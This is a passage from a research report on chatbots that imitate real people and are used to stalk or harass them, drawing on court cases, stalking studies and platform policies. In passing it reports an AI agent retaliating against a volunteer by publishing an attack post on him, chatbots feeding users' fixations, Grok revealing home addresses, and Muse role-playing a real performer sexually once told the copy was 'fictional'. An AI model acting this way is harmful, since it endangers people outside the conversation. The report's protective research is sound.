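The dispute is still open. Weekes and colleagues see more similarities than differences, and note that most cases mix online and offline conduct. The two sides are partly addressing different questions, because Nobles and colleagues start from what the victim goes through and Bocij from what technology lets an offender do. On the first approach, Florence's use of bots was an old offence, since it was part of repeated conduct that frightened a woman. On the second, the bots made a difference, because he could send out invitations in her name without writing each one. For a target, it matters more whether the warning signs from offline cases still work.

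### What predicts persistence and violence

In the Melbourne sample, 58% of stalkers threatened the victim and 36% assaulted them. Of those who made threats, 48% went on to commit an assault, and 77% of those who committed an assault had made threats first. A threat is therefore a serious warning sign, but the absence of threats is only modestly reassuring. Previous convictions and drug or alcohol problems both seemed to predict assault, but only previous convictions still did when the researchers considered the factors together.

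The type of stalker mattered less clearly. According to a summary of the study in the newsletter of the American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law, 87% of resentful stalkers and 71% of rejected ones made threats. But resentful stalkers rarely went beyond threats, and rejected and predatory stalkers committed more of the assaults. *Stalking behaviors presented by ex-intimate stalkers*, based on 1,626 victims' reports, likewise found that ex-partners did more and worse things than acquaintances or strangers, including physical and sexual assault. This evidence suggests that the most worrying person to make a persona bot would be a former partner with a criminal record.

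How long stalking lasts is harder to predict. Rejected and intimacy-seeking stalkers tended to persist longest, but the differences between types were not statistically significant, and neither diagnosis nor gender made a difference. Campaigns as long as Florence's are unusual, but the US Bureau of Justice Statistics found that 11% of stalking victims had been stalked for five years or more.

Bocij suggested that online harassment might end sooner because a stalker who cannot see the victim's fear gets less satisfaction, and may stop, choose someone else or escalate in person. A persona bot can simulate fear or affection on demand. If Bocij was right, such a bot could keep a stalker interested for longer, or it could keep him online instead of approaching the victim in person. Nobody has tested either possibility.

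Researchers have hardly tested the older predictors on cyberstalkers. Weekes and colleagues found one study that applied the five types to them. It covered only 36 cyberstalkers, all from a forensic sample, and classed 75% as rejected and 14%, or five people, as resentful. Weekes and colleagues expect existing tools, including the Stalking Risk Profile, to be useful in online cases, but they call for studies to check this on a broad sample. Ex-partners are more dangerous than other stalkers offline, but they could not say whether this is also true of cyberstalkers.

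Much of the rest of the literature consists of surveys linking cyberstalking to low self-control, emotional difficulties or fear of abandonment. Definitions vary so much that between 4.9% and 50.9% of respondents admit to it, depending on the study. Some studies count checking a partner's messages, so the traits they identify are of little help to police in predicting who will come to a target's house.

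A bot that gives out the target's address also creates a risk that these tools were not designed to measure. An assessor can look up the maker's convictions and ask about his drinking, but knows nothing about the people who get the address from the bot. The maker might pose little physical danger himself and still send a violent stranger to the target.

### Effects on targets

No study has measured how persona bots affect their targets. The closest evidence comes from cyberstalking victims, and Worsley, Wheatcroft and colleagues (2017) give the most detailed account in *Victims' voices*. They analysed a random sample of 100 responses to an online survey publicised by a charity's newsletter and the news media. Respondents answered questions about how the harassment began and what had helped or made it worse. None of the questions were about mental health, but many respondents described their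 symptoms anyway. People who volunteered for the survey may have been worse affected than most, so the study is better evidence of the possible effects of cyberstalking than of how common they are.

Fear was the most common theme in targets' accounts, often with anxiety and depression. Some people had flashbacks or panic attacks, and some reported post-traumatic stress disorder. One felt sick whenever she had to deal with incoming email, and another became suspicious of longtime friends and customers. Others gave up jobs or lost friends. Many were unhappy with the police response, and some thought it had made them worse.

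Stalking can cause lasting harm without physical violence. Thompson (2019), in *All stalking victims suffer lasting psychological damage, new research finds*, reported on a Glasgow Caledonian University survey of 128 victims, whose experiences included suicide attempts, isolation and being forced to move home or change jobs. Stalkers can also cause harm without contacting their victims directly. Weekes and colleagues cite a study in which people whose stalkers had monitored them online reported more fear and disruption than people who had only received unwanted messages.

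The study most relevant to persona bots is Thorburn and Jury's *Relentless, not Romantic* (2019), which surveyed 712 people in New Zealand whose partners or ex-partners had stalked them, and interviewed 18 of them. Stalking by proxy or by digital means left victims with little sense of safety anywhere. It followed them into new relationships and jobs, and into the online spaces where they had found support. Some went back to the abuser because there they could at least roughly predict what would happen. A bot that might send a stranger to the victim at any time takes away that predictability too.

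Stalking can also harm people around the victim. In *The Impact of Stalking and Its Predictors*, Storey, Pina and colleagues (2023) studied stalking victims, 55% of whom had been in a relationship with the stalker. According to Medical Xpress (2023), 35% of the victims said the stalking had affected people around them, such as children, friends and colleagues. Florence's bots could name the professor's husband and a close friend, so visitors could try to find them too.

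Many of the people in Worsley and colleagues' study coped by changing their email address, leaving forums or giving up social media, and for most of them the unwanted contact then stopped. Confronting the stalker often made things worse. Withdrawing like this works when the stalker needs a way to reach the victim. It would do little against a public persona bot, which will keep talking to visitors without further input from the target, even after she has closed all her accounts.

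## What does a bot add to a fake profile?

Abusers were sending strangers to people's doors long before chatbots could help. The best-known target is Matthew Herrick, a New York man whose ex-boyfriend impersonated him on Grindr, a dating app for gay and bisexual men that lists users by how close they are. Herrick had deleted his own profile in November 2015, when the relationship became exclusive, and the couple broke up the following autumn. His lawyers alleged in the *First Amended Complaint* (C. A. Goldberg, PLLC, 2017) that about 1,100 men came to his home and workplace expecting sex from October 2016 to the end of March 2017.

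The ex used Herrick's photographs and accurate details such as his height and weight, but falsely claimed that Herrick was HIV-positive, wanted rough, unprotected sex and had drugs to share. He then messaged interested men in Herrick's name and sent them maps. He told some to expect resistance, as part of a rape fantasy that Herrick had supposedly agreed to. One man whom Herrick's household had turned away came back 15 minutes later, insisting that Herrick had just messaged him to return. On 17 January 2017 thirteen men turned up, six of them at the restaurant within four minutes. Other people phoned the restaurant and threatened to beat Herrick over racist messages he had never sent.

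These are allegations, and the courts dismissed Herrick's suit against Grindr before any trial, so nobody tested the numbers. The judges in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Herrick v. Grindr LLC* (2019) gave the same outline, in which the ex made the profiles, wrote to other users as Herrick and directed them to his home and workplace. The total, about six men a day, may be too high, because the lawyers counted only 57 men, or about two a day, during the 27 days when a court order required Grindr to disable the profiles. Even at that rate, nearly 400 men would have come over the six months.

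Herrick was not the only person targeted this way. *A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018), a study of how abusive partners in New York City use technology, includes a case manager's account of a woman whose abuser had more than 25 people ringing her doorbell every night, hoping to "hook up". The case manager had worked with two such clients in the past month. She had trouble getting the advertisements removed because the sites replied that somebody had paid for them legally.

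### What changes when a bot does the talking

A fake profile needs a person to answer the messages. If 50 strangers each sent 20 messages to someone posing as the target, writing the 1,000 replies at a minute each would take nearly 17 hours. Once set up, a persona bot could write them all, at any hour and to several strangers at the same time.

Determined harassers manage without a bot. If each of Herrick's 1,100 visitors had sent 20 messages, his ex would have needed about two hours a day for six months to answer them, and more if he also wrote to men who never came. He seems to have saved time by reusing text, since visitors received many of the same phrases, including a note that the buzzer was faulty. A bot would therefore help someone like him less than it would help a person who would otherwise lose interest after a weekend.

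A bot also stays consistent more easily. Herrick's ex sometimes ran several profiles at once, and they contradicted each other about what Herrick wanted in bed. A bot works from the same character definition in every chat, so the facts in it tend to stay the same, as Kieserman and colleagues found when they asked characters their age. Details the definition leaves out can change between chats, so a bot might tell two visitors the same thing about the target's job but different things about her marriage.

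The bot will also repeat personal details on request. An impersonator on a dating app gives out an address one conversation at a time and can withhold it from a stranger who seems too dangerous. With a bot like those Florence made of the professor, nobody screens the people who ask. The target may not realise that the bot gives out her address, because its page may show only a name, a picture and a greeting. If the maker never supplied an address, the model could make one up and send a stranger to the home of an uninvolved person.

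Fake profiles and bots both spread lies, but a person chooses them with more skill. Herrick's ex told visitors to expect resistance, which gave them a reason to ignore Herrick when he told them to leave. A model invents things without such a plan, so most of its inventions would probably do less damage. But nobody knows everything a bot has made up. Herrick learned from his visitors what they had been expecting, and he put up signs in the building's windows warning Grindr users about the fake profile. The target of a bot might have to correct a different story each time.

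The bot also tends to make up things that suit the visitor. In *Invisible No More*, a British report on chatbots and violence against women, McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026) argue that companies train models to win users' approval, which makes the models tend to go along with whatever story the user starts. If a visitor asks a bot of a real woman whether she would like him to come over, the bot may well say yes, even if its maker never planned for it to invite anyone.

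Finally, a bot keeps replying after its maker loses interest or goes to prison, for as long as the platform keeps it online. Strangers can still look at an abandoned fake profile, and may act on what it contains, but nobody answers their messages or gives them directions. Florence's bots could have kept replying after his arrest, but prosecutors have not described what became of them.

A bot goes out of date once its maker abandons it. Florence set up notifications that told him when his victims' online biographies changed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, so he could have kept up with a new job or employer. An abandoned bot will keep giving out the old address after the target moves. Moving would then protect the target, but people sent by the bot could still harass the next tenant.

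### Where a fake profile works better

Most people on a character platform know that the characters are software. On a site full of fictional characters, an invitation to meet looks like part of a story, and most visitors would probably never think of acting on it. A man who receives the same invitation on Grindr has good reason to think that a real person sent it, and he is probably there to meet somebody.

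Distance can also protect the target from visits in person. Grindr showed the fake profiles to men who were already nearby. Character platforms are for conversation, so a bot's users can live anywhere. If 1,000 strangers talked to a bot of a woman in Leeds, perhaps only a handful would live close enough to knock on her door that evening. The others could still phone or email her if the bot gave out her number or email address.

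A human impersonator can also react to what happens outside the chat, as Herrick's ex seems to have done when he sent a man back after 15 minutes. A bot gets no information about a failed visit unless the visitor returns to the chat and mentions it.

A stranger who knows he is talking to a bot can still get accurate information from it, such as a real address. He may even find the bot more interesting if he suspects that someone based it on a real woman.

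For some women, the exposure itself is dangerous, whether or not anyone believes what they see. Eva Blum-Dumontet of Chayn, a charity that supports survivors of abuse, told McGlynn and colleagues about women in communities where people might use a picture of a woman in a bikini to justify "honour" violence. One woman had told the charity that a picture of her could get her killed. A sexual chatbot with such a woman's name and photograph might put her at similar risk, even if her relatives knew that a machine had written the messages.

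A company that hosts a bot can end all of the bot's conversations by deleting it. The company's records may also show who made the bot and what it told each visitor, so in principle the company could work out which strangers have the target's address. Dating apps keep records too, but they were of little use to Herrick. Grindr's lawyers told Herrick's lawyers that the company could not search for photographs or the contents of chats. They suggested that he persuade the men who came to his door to mark the fake profiles as favourites and photograph their chats.

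Deletion does not stop a maker from starting again. The American magazine Reason (2019) reported that whenever Grindr blocked one of the fake profiles, the ex created another with different details. Herrick's lawyers disputed that Grindr had blocked any, alleging that about 100 reports had produced, at best, an automatic message of thanks. A maker who loses a bot can also build a new one, without having to resume hundreds of conversations by hand.

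An abuser could combine the two methods by having a language model write the messages for a fake dating profile. This would save him the typing, and the strangers would still believe they were talking to a person. McGlynn and colleagues worry that AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with little human oversight, could collect information about a target and run a harassment campaign. In one incident they cite, a volunteer rejected an agent's code, and the agent then searched the web for information about him and published a post attacking him. A target would probably have more to fear from a fake dating profile run this way than from a persona bot on a site where everyone expects to be talking to software.

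### How persona bots fit the study of tech abuse

Persona bots are easy to make, which fits earlier research on tech abuse. Freed and colleagues held 11 focus groups with 39 survivors, all women, and interviewed 50 professionals who worked with survivors, including social workers, lawyers and police officers. They counted 27 kinds of attack, few of which required any technical skill. Abusers guessed passwords, turned on phone-finding apps, or paid the family's phone bill and read the call records. They could buy ready-made tools for harder attacks, such as spying on a phone.

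Researchers introduced the term "UI-bound adversary" (UI stands for user interface) for an abuser who gets into the victim's phone or account and then does only what the ordinary screens allow. He usually gets in because he knows the password or can force her to reveal it. The maker of a persona bot also needs only an ordinary screen with a few boxes to fill in, but he is not strictly a UI-bound adversary, because he works from his own account. The target therefore cannot lock him out by changing her passwords or buying a new phone, which are among the first things survivors are advised to do.

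Persona bots fit better among the attacks that need no access to the victim's devices. Freed and colleagues include fake profiles and sexual advertisements in this group, along with harassment by third parties, which 12 participants described. The third party was often the abuser's new girlfriend, who believed his lies about the victim. Several survivors found such harassment especially hard to cope with because they did not know who was behind it. A target who receives messages from a bot's visitors is in much the same position.

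In 2018 the researchers pointed out that an abuser's fake account could be harder to identify if he ran it by hand than if he used a bot. On a character platform every character is openly automated, so automation is no sign of abuse. The researchers also proposed a safety review in which an engineer works out how an abuser could use each new feature to hurt somebody, and this suits character platforms well. An engineer who reviewed a character-creation page this way would soon ask whether it should accept a private person's street address.

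Thomas, Akhawe and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, drew up a broader classification from more than 150 research papers and news stories. They sorted online attacks into seven classes by their intended audience, whether they use text or images, and what they require, such as deceiving an audience or getting private information. The last column of the table applies these classes to persona bots.

| Class | What defines it | Would a persona bot count? |
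|---|---|---|
| Toxic content | Harmful messages or images, with no special access or deception | Yes, if the maker sends the target the bot's insults |
| Content leakage | Private information shown to an audience | Yes, if the bot gives out an address or a secret |
| Overloading | Many people or messages swamping the target | Only if visitors contact the target in large numbers |
| False reporting | Tricking the police or a platform into acting against the target | No |
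| Impersonation | Deceiving an audience by posing as the target | Only if visitors are meant to believe it |
| Surveillance | Spying through the target's devices or accounts | No, though the maker may have spied to gather material |
| Lockout and control | Interfering with the target's devices or accounts | No |

Some persona bots may not count as impersonation under Thomas and colleagues' definition, although they put a case very similar to Herrick's in that category. The definition requires the attacker to deceive an audience, and they exclude satire for that reason. If a bot's page makes clear that it is software and visitors understand this, the maker has arguably deceived nobody. The bot may still be cruel or reveal secrets, which would put it under toxic content or content leakage.

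The classification also starts from the attacker's intent to hurt or control the target. This works for Florence, but less well for the Crecente bot, whose maker showed no sign of malice, or for a joke bot of a teacher that starts making sexual remarks its maker never wrote. The classification may leave out such cases, where the harm can be real although nobody intended it.

Content leakage doesn't fit perfectly either. A typical doxing post shows the target's address to everyone, including the target and any moderator, but a persona bot may give it to one visitor and not mention it to the next. Somebody checking the bot on the target's behalf could have a long, harmless conversation with it and conclude that nothing was wrong.

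The older research is still relevant. Thomas and colleagues also surveyed 50,000 people in 22 countries between 2016 and 2018. On average across the countries, 5% reported that someone they knew had impersonated them online. The figure for the United States was 2%. Respondents were not asked how, so the figures cover everything from a prank account to a campaign like the one against Herrick. They still suggest that many people had the motive and means to impersonate someone they knew before chatbots could do the work for them.

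### What charities and clinics have found about generative AI

Research on chatbots and abuse is recent, and little of it deals with bots of real people. McGlynn and colleagues reviewed more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 that addressed violence against women and girls involving chatbots. Six of the 12 were about Replika, where each user talks to their own companion, so they could provide little evidence about what happens when strangers talk to a public bot of someone else.

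The report divides such abuse into four types. In chatbot-driven abuse, the chatbot starts the abuse, for example by making unwanted sexual advances to a user. In chatbot-enabled abuse, it helps a user harm someone else, for example with advice on stalking. Chatbot-simulated abuse is role-play of acts such as rape, and chatbot-normalising abuse consists of replies that excuse or trivialise violence. A hostile persona bot is closest to the enabled type, but it carries out part of the harassment itself by talking to strangers in the target's name. A private bot that its maker uses to act out an assault on a real woman would count as simulated abuse.

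McGlynn and colleagues also found that the filters companies use to block harmful messages check one message at a time, so they may pass a series of questions that are harmless individually but together amount to help with stalking. A persona bot could pose a similar problem. Separate remarks about the target's gym, her working hours and the street where she parks may each look innocent, but a stranger can combine them to work out where to find her.

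Other organisations have mostly raised concerns about what chatbots do to the people who use them. Trust-and-safety professionals who took part in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) feared that persona bots of specific people, such as celebrities or historical figures, could form relationships with users and influence them, or encourage offline harm. In Britain, the Morning Star reported that the End Violence Against Women Coalition had compiled evidence of chatbots encouraging boys and men to abuse women, and had warned about AI companions' effect on ideas about relationships. A woman whose ex makes a bot of her may never use a chatbot herself, so these warnings apply to her only indirectly.

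The term "compositional deepfake" fits her case better. UN Women's *How AI is exacerbating technology-facilitated violence against women and girls* (2026) uses it for fake material in several media that appears to confirm one story, such as invented news reports backed by photographs, video and social media comments. A persona bot could be part of such a fake. Florence already had most of the pieces, since he made altered images, impostor accounts and chatbots of the same professor. A stranger who doubted one of them could have found apparent confirmation in another.

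Tech clinics, where specialists help survivors of abuse secure their phones and accounts, are well placed to notice if persona bots become more common. But the clinics are short of staff, and survivors may turn to an AI chatbot first, according to *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026). In that study, experts reviewed answers to questions about tech abuse from four language models, two of them built specifically to address partner violence. They rated most answers inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe, and 60% lacked critical safety warnings, as *Same violence, different answer* (2026) summarises the results.

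The researchers submitted their paper in January 2026, so newer models may do better. A target who asks about a persona bot would still be asking about a much less familiar problem than a tracked phone. She may also have to describe it to a service that does not explain what happens to her messages. *Same violence, different answer* cites a finding that 16 of 36 chatbots built to help with domestic violence had no privacy policy.

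## Is a bot that only its maker uses a form of harassment?

A bot that only its maker uses is usually not harassment while the target doesn't know about it. It sends her no messages and puts nobody in touch with her, whereas Florence's public bots led strangers to pull into the professor's driveway and park outside her house, according to McGlynn and colleagues. The maker has still used her identity without her permission, and talking to the bot may change how he treats her. Other people may also gain access to it.

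### Vanniall's test of Muse

Muse is a personal assistant for adults that Meta launched in September 2026. Users can ask it to play a character for the length of a conversation, without first building one as they would on a character platform.

Fans had told the adult performer Vanniall that they "practiced" talking to her with chatbots. Cole (2026), in *'No One Is Like This:' Muse Sexts While Roleplaying as Real People*, reported what happened when she tried it herself, playing a fan who wanted to rehearse meeting her at a convention. Muse first told her it had no private details about Vanniall, then summarised her public life, including her complaint that Meta restricts adult performers while its own chatbot talks about sex. It agreed to stay in character as her for a friendly meeting.

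Muse then refused to play a version of Vanniall who never said no, especially to anything sexual. When she described the event as an adult convention and suggested inferring from her films and posts what she would agree to, it refused again, replying, "Her work boundaries aren't personal consent to this roleplay."

It was still willing to play a "fictional" copy, which Cole found indistinguishable from the real Vanniall. The copy accepted and escalated every advance, including sex in public on the convention floor, and never suggested stopping or going somewhere else. In a similar real incident, a drunk fan at a convention had tried to pull Vanniall towards the bathrooms and let go only when she mentioned calling security. She had wanted to see whether Muse would discourage a man like that. "Women aren't like this, no one is like this," she said of the transcript.

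Cole ran a similar test and got a similar result. Two testers who were deliberately pushing cannot show how often fans do this, but their tests show that a widely used assistant will do it with little prompting. In *Meta Grants More Freedom to Chatbots Than Sex Workers (with Vanniall)*, Cole (2026) reports that Muse later said it had known it was crossing a major line. This is weak evidence, since language models often produce plausible confessions when users accuse them. The two refusals are better evidence, because they show that the model could recognise the problem with a sexual role-play of a real person. Calling the copy fictional did not solve that problem.

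Meta's known answers, given about a month before Cole's report, are about sexual chat in general. 林 (2026), in *Muse成人對話引爭議，Meta區分私密聊天與社群推廣*, summarises what two spokespeople told the magazine WIRED. One said that adults can choose to have sexual conversations and that Meta does not block what he called legal adult behaviour. The other said that an adult's private chat with an AI is different from promoting services on social media. Neither answer, as 林 reports them, addresses role-play of someone who has not agreed to it. Muse's terms ban intimate images made without consent and violations of privacy, but it is unclear whether Meta thinks either ban covers role-play in words.

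A role-play like this leaves a target even less to find than a private character does, because it has no character page and exists only in one user's chat. It also takes less work. The user did not have to write a character definition, because Muse could look up a performer with more than 100,000 Instagram followers on its own.

### Chatbots that feed a fixation

A chatbot can worsen a fixation without imitating the target. McGlynn and colleagues quote a February 2026 Futurism report of at least ten cases in which chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, had fed a user's fixation on another real person. Some chatbots encouraged the false idea that the two shared a special or even "divine" bond. Others drew the user into conspiracy theories or insisted that the other person had gravely wronged the user. In some cases the chatbot kept doing this while the user went on to harassment, stalking or domestic abuse.

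In most of these cases, the user talked to a chatbot *about* the other person, as Brett Dadig allegedly did with ChatGPT, and the chatbot acted as a friend or adviser instead of imitating that person. The cases are therefore poor evidence of how often people use chatbots to imitate their targets, or of what happens when they do.

They do suggest that a chatbot which goes along with its user can endanger someone outside the conversation. A persona bot would agree while speaking as the target, saying "I do love you" instead of "she probably loves you". But a maker who wrote the bot's character definition has more reason to remember that its declarations of love are artificial.

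Ten cases collected by journalists also cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. Some of these people might have become stalkers anyway, and people who are already obsessed may be more likely to spend hours talking to a chatbot about their obsession. The OECD incident database's entry on the Dadig case, *ChatGPT Cited in Stalking and Harassment Case Involving Multiple Women* (2025), lists ChatGPT as directly contributing to the harm, but it relies on news reports of what prosecutors alleged.

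General assistants can also help a fixated user find the real person. Futurism's *Partner In Crime* reported that xAI's chatbot Grok would give out accurate home addresses of people who were not public figures, sometimes with unrequested phone numbers and relatives' addresses. A man who has an assistant role-play his ex may be able to use the same assistant to find out where she lives now, if it can search the web.

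### Does private role-play rehearse contact or replace it?

McGlynn and colleagues argue that acting out abuse with a chatbot can be practice for real abuse and make users less sensitive to it. A man who imagines a scene has to invent both sides, whereas a chatbot answers him, adapts to what he says and keeps the scene going. They think this active, personal involvement may blur the line between fantasy and everyday life. In March 2026 they expected such role-plays to start mimicking identifiable people, and by November Vanniall had shown one that did.

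What a user learns from a bot of a real woman applies to someone he can go and meet. Vanniall's schedule is public, so a fan who had practised with the bot could turn up at her next convention expecting her to behave like it. Her imaginary fan had told the chatbot that he wanted to learn how to talk to women.

A bot that objects may not be much better than one that doesn't. McGlynn and colleagues report that when the writer Laura Bates introduced a rape scenario on an app called EVA AI, the character said no but did not end the conversation. A user could conclude that a woman's objections are part of the scene.

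The opposite argument is that a private bot replaces contact with the real person. The maker might spend an evening pleading with the bot instead of phoning an ex, and can type things to it that would terrify her if she read them. This argument is more plausible for an intimacy seeker than for a man who wants his former partner to suffer.

The case of CarynAI fits both arguments. The influencer Caryn Marjorie released this bot of herself in 2023, and fans paid a dollar a minute to chat with it. They spent $70,000 in the first week, according to The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. Many of the chats became sexually aggressive, and the bot went along with this and sometimes started the sexual talk itself. Marjorie moved the bot to a second company, which made it friendlier and less romantic. Users still became aggressive, and she ended that version in early 2024. She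 felt that some of the messages would have been illegal if sent to a real person.

Users may have sent the bot messages that they would otherwise have sent to Marjorie, or the bot may have drawn out fantasies that they would never have put into words. To tell which happened, one would need to know whether those users contacted Marjorie more or less often after they started paying for the bot, and the account does not include that information.

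James Florence's case is slight evidence against the idea that a private bot replaces harassment of the real person, because it is a single case and he was unusually persistent. He harassed the professor even though the assistant on his Snapchat account looked like her, which gave him a private imitation of her as well as the public ones.

A proper test would follow people known to be fixated on someone and record how often they approached that person before and after they began using a bot. The research that McGlynn and colleagues reviewed falls well short of that. Of their 12 relevant studies, nine relied on data from 2023 or earlier and only five were peer-reviewed. Their examples for the rehearsal argument mostly show what chatbots will act out and give little evidence of what the users did next.

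A bot can replace the real person only while its service stays up. Fans lost access to the first CarynAI when police arrested its host's chief executive for attempted arson. A stalker who depended on a bot could lose it just as suddenly, and might then go back to pursuing the real person.

For now, a psychiatrist or police officer who learns that a stalker has a private bot of his victim should probably not find it reassuring, since it shows at least that he is still preoccupied with her. The chat logs, if anyone can get them, may be more useful than the bot's existence, because begging the bot for forgiveness suggests a different risk from using it to rehearse an attack.

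### What is wrong if the target never finds out?

The maker of a bot can wrong its target by using her likeness without her consent and, separately, by frightening her. If she never learns about the bot, he has not frightened her, so he has not stalked her in the ordinary sense, and the fear or distress that stalking laws usually require is also missing.

It is harder to say whether he has wronged her by using her likeness. People imagine conversations with their exes all the time, and most would not call that a wrong, even when the imagined conversation is sexual or cruel. A chatbot that plays the ex in private seems similar, though its dialogue is more convincing. On this view, using one is unhealthy at worst, and a rule against it would amount to policing fantasy.

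A person can be wronged without knowing it. A man who secretly watches a woman undress wrongs her even if she never finds out, because she had the right to decide who saw her. A private bot resembles this most when its maker builds it from things the person it copies gave him in confidence, such as messages, intimate photographs or voice recordings, and least when he writes a few lines from memory. Vanniall's case falls in between, since the copy drew on facts she had made public but used them for sex she had not agreed to.

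A bot also differs from a daydream because the maker sends details about the target to a company, which stores them, may use them to train its models, and could leak them. Even if the target is never harmed, the maker has risked her privacy without giving her a chance to refuse.

Unlike an unwitting target, Marjorie had agreed to the use of her likeness and had sold the rights to it, so the bot itself did not violate her consent. Still, reading the chats horrified her. She was most disturbed by how readily the bot went along with users' darkest fantasies about her.

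Not knowing about a bot can spare a target distress, but it also prevents her from doing anything about it. She cannot warn her employer that someone is obsessed with her or ask a company to delete the bot, and she would find it hard to sue. McGlynn and colleagues point out, for example, that someone bringing a defamation claim in England over a chatbot's output to its user might struggle to find out that the output existed.

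### How a private bot becomes public

The company that runs a private bot can still see it. CarynAI's users may not have realised this when they typed messages that Marjorie later read.

Hackers can also steal what users tell a private bot. 404 Media's *Hacked ‘AI Girlfriend’ Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse* described a database stolen from Muah.ai, a site where users created "uncensored" AI sexual partners. The database linked users' prompts to their email addresses, many of which seemed to be personal accounts with real names. If a user had described an ex in enough detail, a leak like that would expose her as well as him, and a stranger could learn where to find her.

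Software faults could also expose private chats. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (November 2026) reported on internal posts in which Meta employees said Muse had sent them messages that seemed meant for other people. One man who mostly asked Muse about fishing weather received two bank balances that were not his. Employees worried that Muse was mixing up accounts, but it may have invented the balances, since it also made up information about purchases. If it was mixing up accounts, a sexual role-play about a real person could reach a stranger or someone who knew her in the same way.

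Private bots probably reach other people more often because their makers share them. Someone who built a bot as a private joke may show it to friends or send them the link. He may also post screenshots, which can be worse than the bot because they may no longer show that a machine wrote the words. A cropped picture of a chat under the target's name could easily pass for her own messages.

Finally, the maker may tell the target. Vanniall learned about her imitations from fans, some of whom may have meant it as a compliment. A message saying "I still talk to you every night" could be a threat if it comes from a former partner, especially if he attaches an extract from the chat. If he keeps sending such messages, he is harassing her, even if no one else uses the bot. He may not need to have built one, because she could not check, and the claim alone could frighten her.

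## Which platforms allow bots of real people, and whose consent do they ask for?

Most character platforms have rules against bots of private people. Their rules on celebrities differ, and very few platforms ask for evidence that the person imitated has agreed. Someone with a grudge can therefore usually make a bot without asking anyone, at the risk that the platform will later delete it.

### The rules side by side

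Character.AI tells users not to impersonate "public figures or private individuals", or use anyone's name, likeness or persona without permission. The wording comes from ConductAtlas' *Impersonation Prohibition*, a May 2026 record by an independent service that tracks companies' policies. ConductAtlas found the same text in October.

The guidelines also refer to "permissible contexts" without defining them. The August 2025 terms of service are a little clearer. They make an exception for parody and commentary, according to Terms.Law (2026), which publishes automated readings of such documents. The exception seems to apply equally to a bot that mocks a president and one that mocks a 15-year-old classmate.

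In practice, Character.AI hosts many bots of famous people. *Character.AI*, by Australia's online safety regulator eSafety, describes them as an ordinary part of the service. Internet Matters, a British organisation that advises parents, found bots of Jeffrey Epstein and Ghislaine Maxwell there.

JanitorAI has the most detailed rules. Its *Harassment* policy, last edited on 5 November 2026, bans any character that recreates a private person, even one that has only the person's name and looks nothing like them. A disclaimer or fictional setting doesn't exempt a character if the person is still identifiable. The policy also bans sharing someone's address, workplace, school or private conversations without their explicit consent, which covers much of what Florence put into his bots.

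JanitorAI allows bots of widely recognised celebrities but not of streamers, influencers or sex workers, so Vanniall would have more protection there than Timothée Chalamet. The company does not explain the distinction, but it is defensible because influencers and performers often talk to fans directly, so a visitor could more easily believe that a chat with one was real. Most of them also have no studio or lawyers to complain for them.

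JanitorAI's *Real Life Tragedies* rules, edited in June 2026, also ban bots of crime victims and their families, even in satire. They ban bots of real criminals, living politicians and their families, and dictators of any period too, although Napoleon and Julius Caesar are allowed. These rules would exclude the bots of Jennifer Crecente, Brianna Ghey and Ghey's mother. The bots of Sewell Setzer would be excluded only if the ban on private individuals covers people who have died, which JanitorAI does not specify.

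Other companies have shorter rules. CrushOn.AI, one of the sites Florence used, bans "real life images", 404 Media reported. Cantina, an app whose members make and share bots, requires the express consent of any real person a bot impersonates, according to its *Community Guidelines and Policies*. RIRU is a service that allows only drawn artwork. Its *Community Guidelines* bar characters of real people even if they have agreed, and do not let users upload photographs or recordings of themselves.

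Meta applies its general Community Standards to AI-generated content. Its policy on celebrity characters became public in August 2025, when the company told Reuters that it allowed them if they were labeled as parody.

In the table, a dash marks a point on which no specific rule is known.

| Platform, date of rule | Private individuals | Public figures | The dead | Sexual content | Proof of consent | Labels |
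|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, 2025–26 | With permission, or as parody or commentary | Same | — | Not allowed | None mentioned | — |
| JanitorAI, 2026 | No | Celebrities yes; influencers, streamers, sex workers and living politicians no | Some historical figures yes; crime victims and dictators no | No degrading content about real people | None mentioned | A disclaimer does not excuse a banned bot |
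| CrushOn.AI, 2024 | No images | No images | — | Allowed | — | — |
| Cantina, undated | With express consent | With express consent, or as parody | — | No sexualised likenesses | — | Parody must be clear |
| RIRU, undated | No, even with consent | Same, though some parody may be allowed | — | — | Consent makes no difference | Parody must be labelled |
| Meta, 2025 | — | As parody | — | No intimate images of celebrities | — | Parody must be labelled |

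Most of these rules are written about living people. Character.AI requires "permission", for example, but it is unclear who could have given it for a bot of Jennifer Crecente, who had died. Her father seems the obvious person, but the bot's maker never asked him.

### Banning real people altogether

A complete ban on bots of real people is the easiest rule to apply once someone complains. The target only has to show that the bot depicts her. She doesn't have to prove that she never agreed to it, and the maker can't defend himself with an old message in which she said it sounded fun. The ban also covers joke bots of teachers, whose makers may not realize that anyone would mind.

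RIRU does not allow bots of real people even when those people want to be copied. An influencer could not run an official bot of herself for her fans, and a user could not make a copy of himself to talk to.

A ban on bots of real people is much weaker before anyone complains, because moderators have to recognise the person themselves. JanitorAI removes characters modelled on a private person "in a recognizable way". Almost any moderator would recognise a bot of Taylor Swift, but only a teacher's pupils and colleagues would recognise a bot of that teacher. These bans therefore protect celebrities best, although private people have fewer ways to defend themselves.

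A ban on personal details avoids part of this problem. A moderator can see that a character definition contains a street address without knowing whose address it is, and a fictional character rarely needs a real one. Florence's bots would have failed such a check even if the moderator had not recognized the professor.

### What CrushOn.AI's ban did not cover

CrushOn.AI's published ban on images did not stop Florence from using the site for his bots of the professor. The ban covered celebrities, politicians and "those you may personally know", which included her.

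The rule may not have existed when he made the bots, since 404 Media quoted it only after his arrest. If it did exist, he broke it, and the company either didn't notice or noticed and left the bots up. CrushOn.AI did not answer 404 Media's request for comment.

The ban's wording would have been a problem in any case, because the version 404 Media quoted covers only pictures. Court records show that Florence used the professor's image, so he would have broken the rule. But if he had removed the picture and left her name, date of birth, home address and husband's job in the character definition, the bot would still have invited strangers to her house, and the ban would not have applied. Rules about images make sense for a site worried about deepfakes, but they don't cover a persona bot's conversation.

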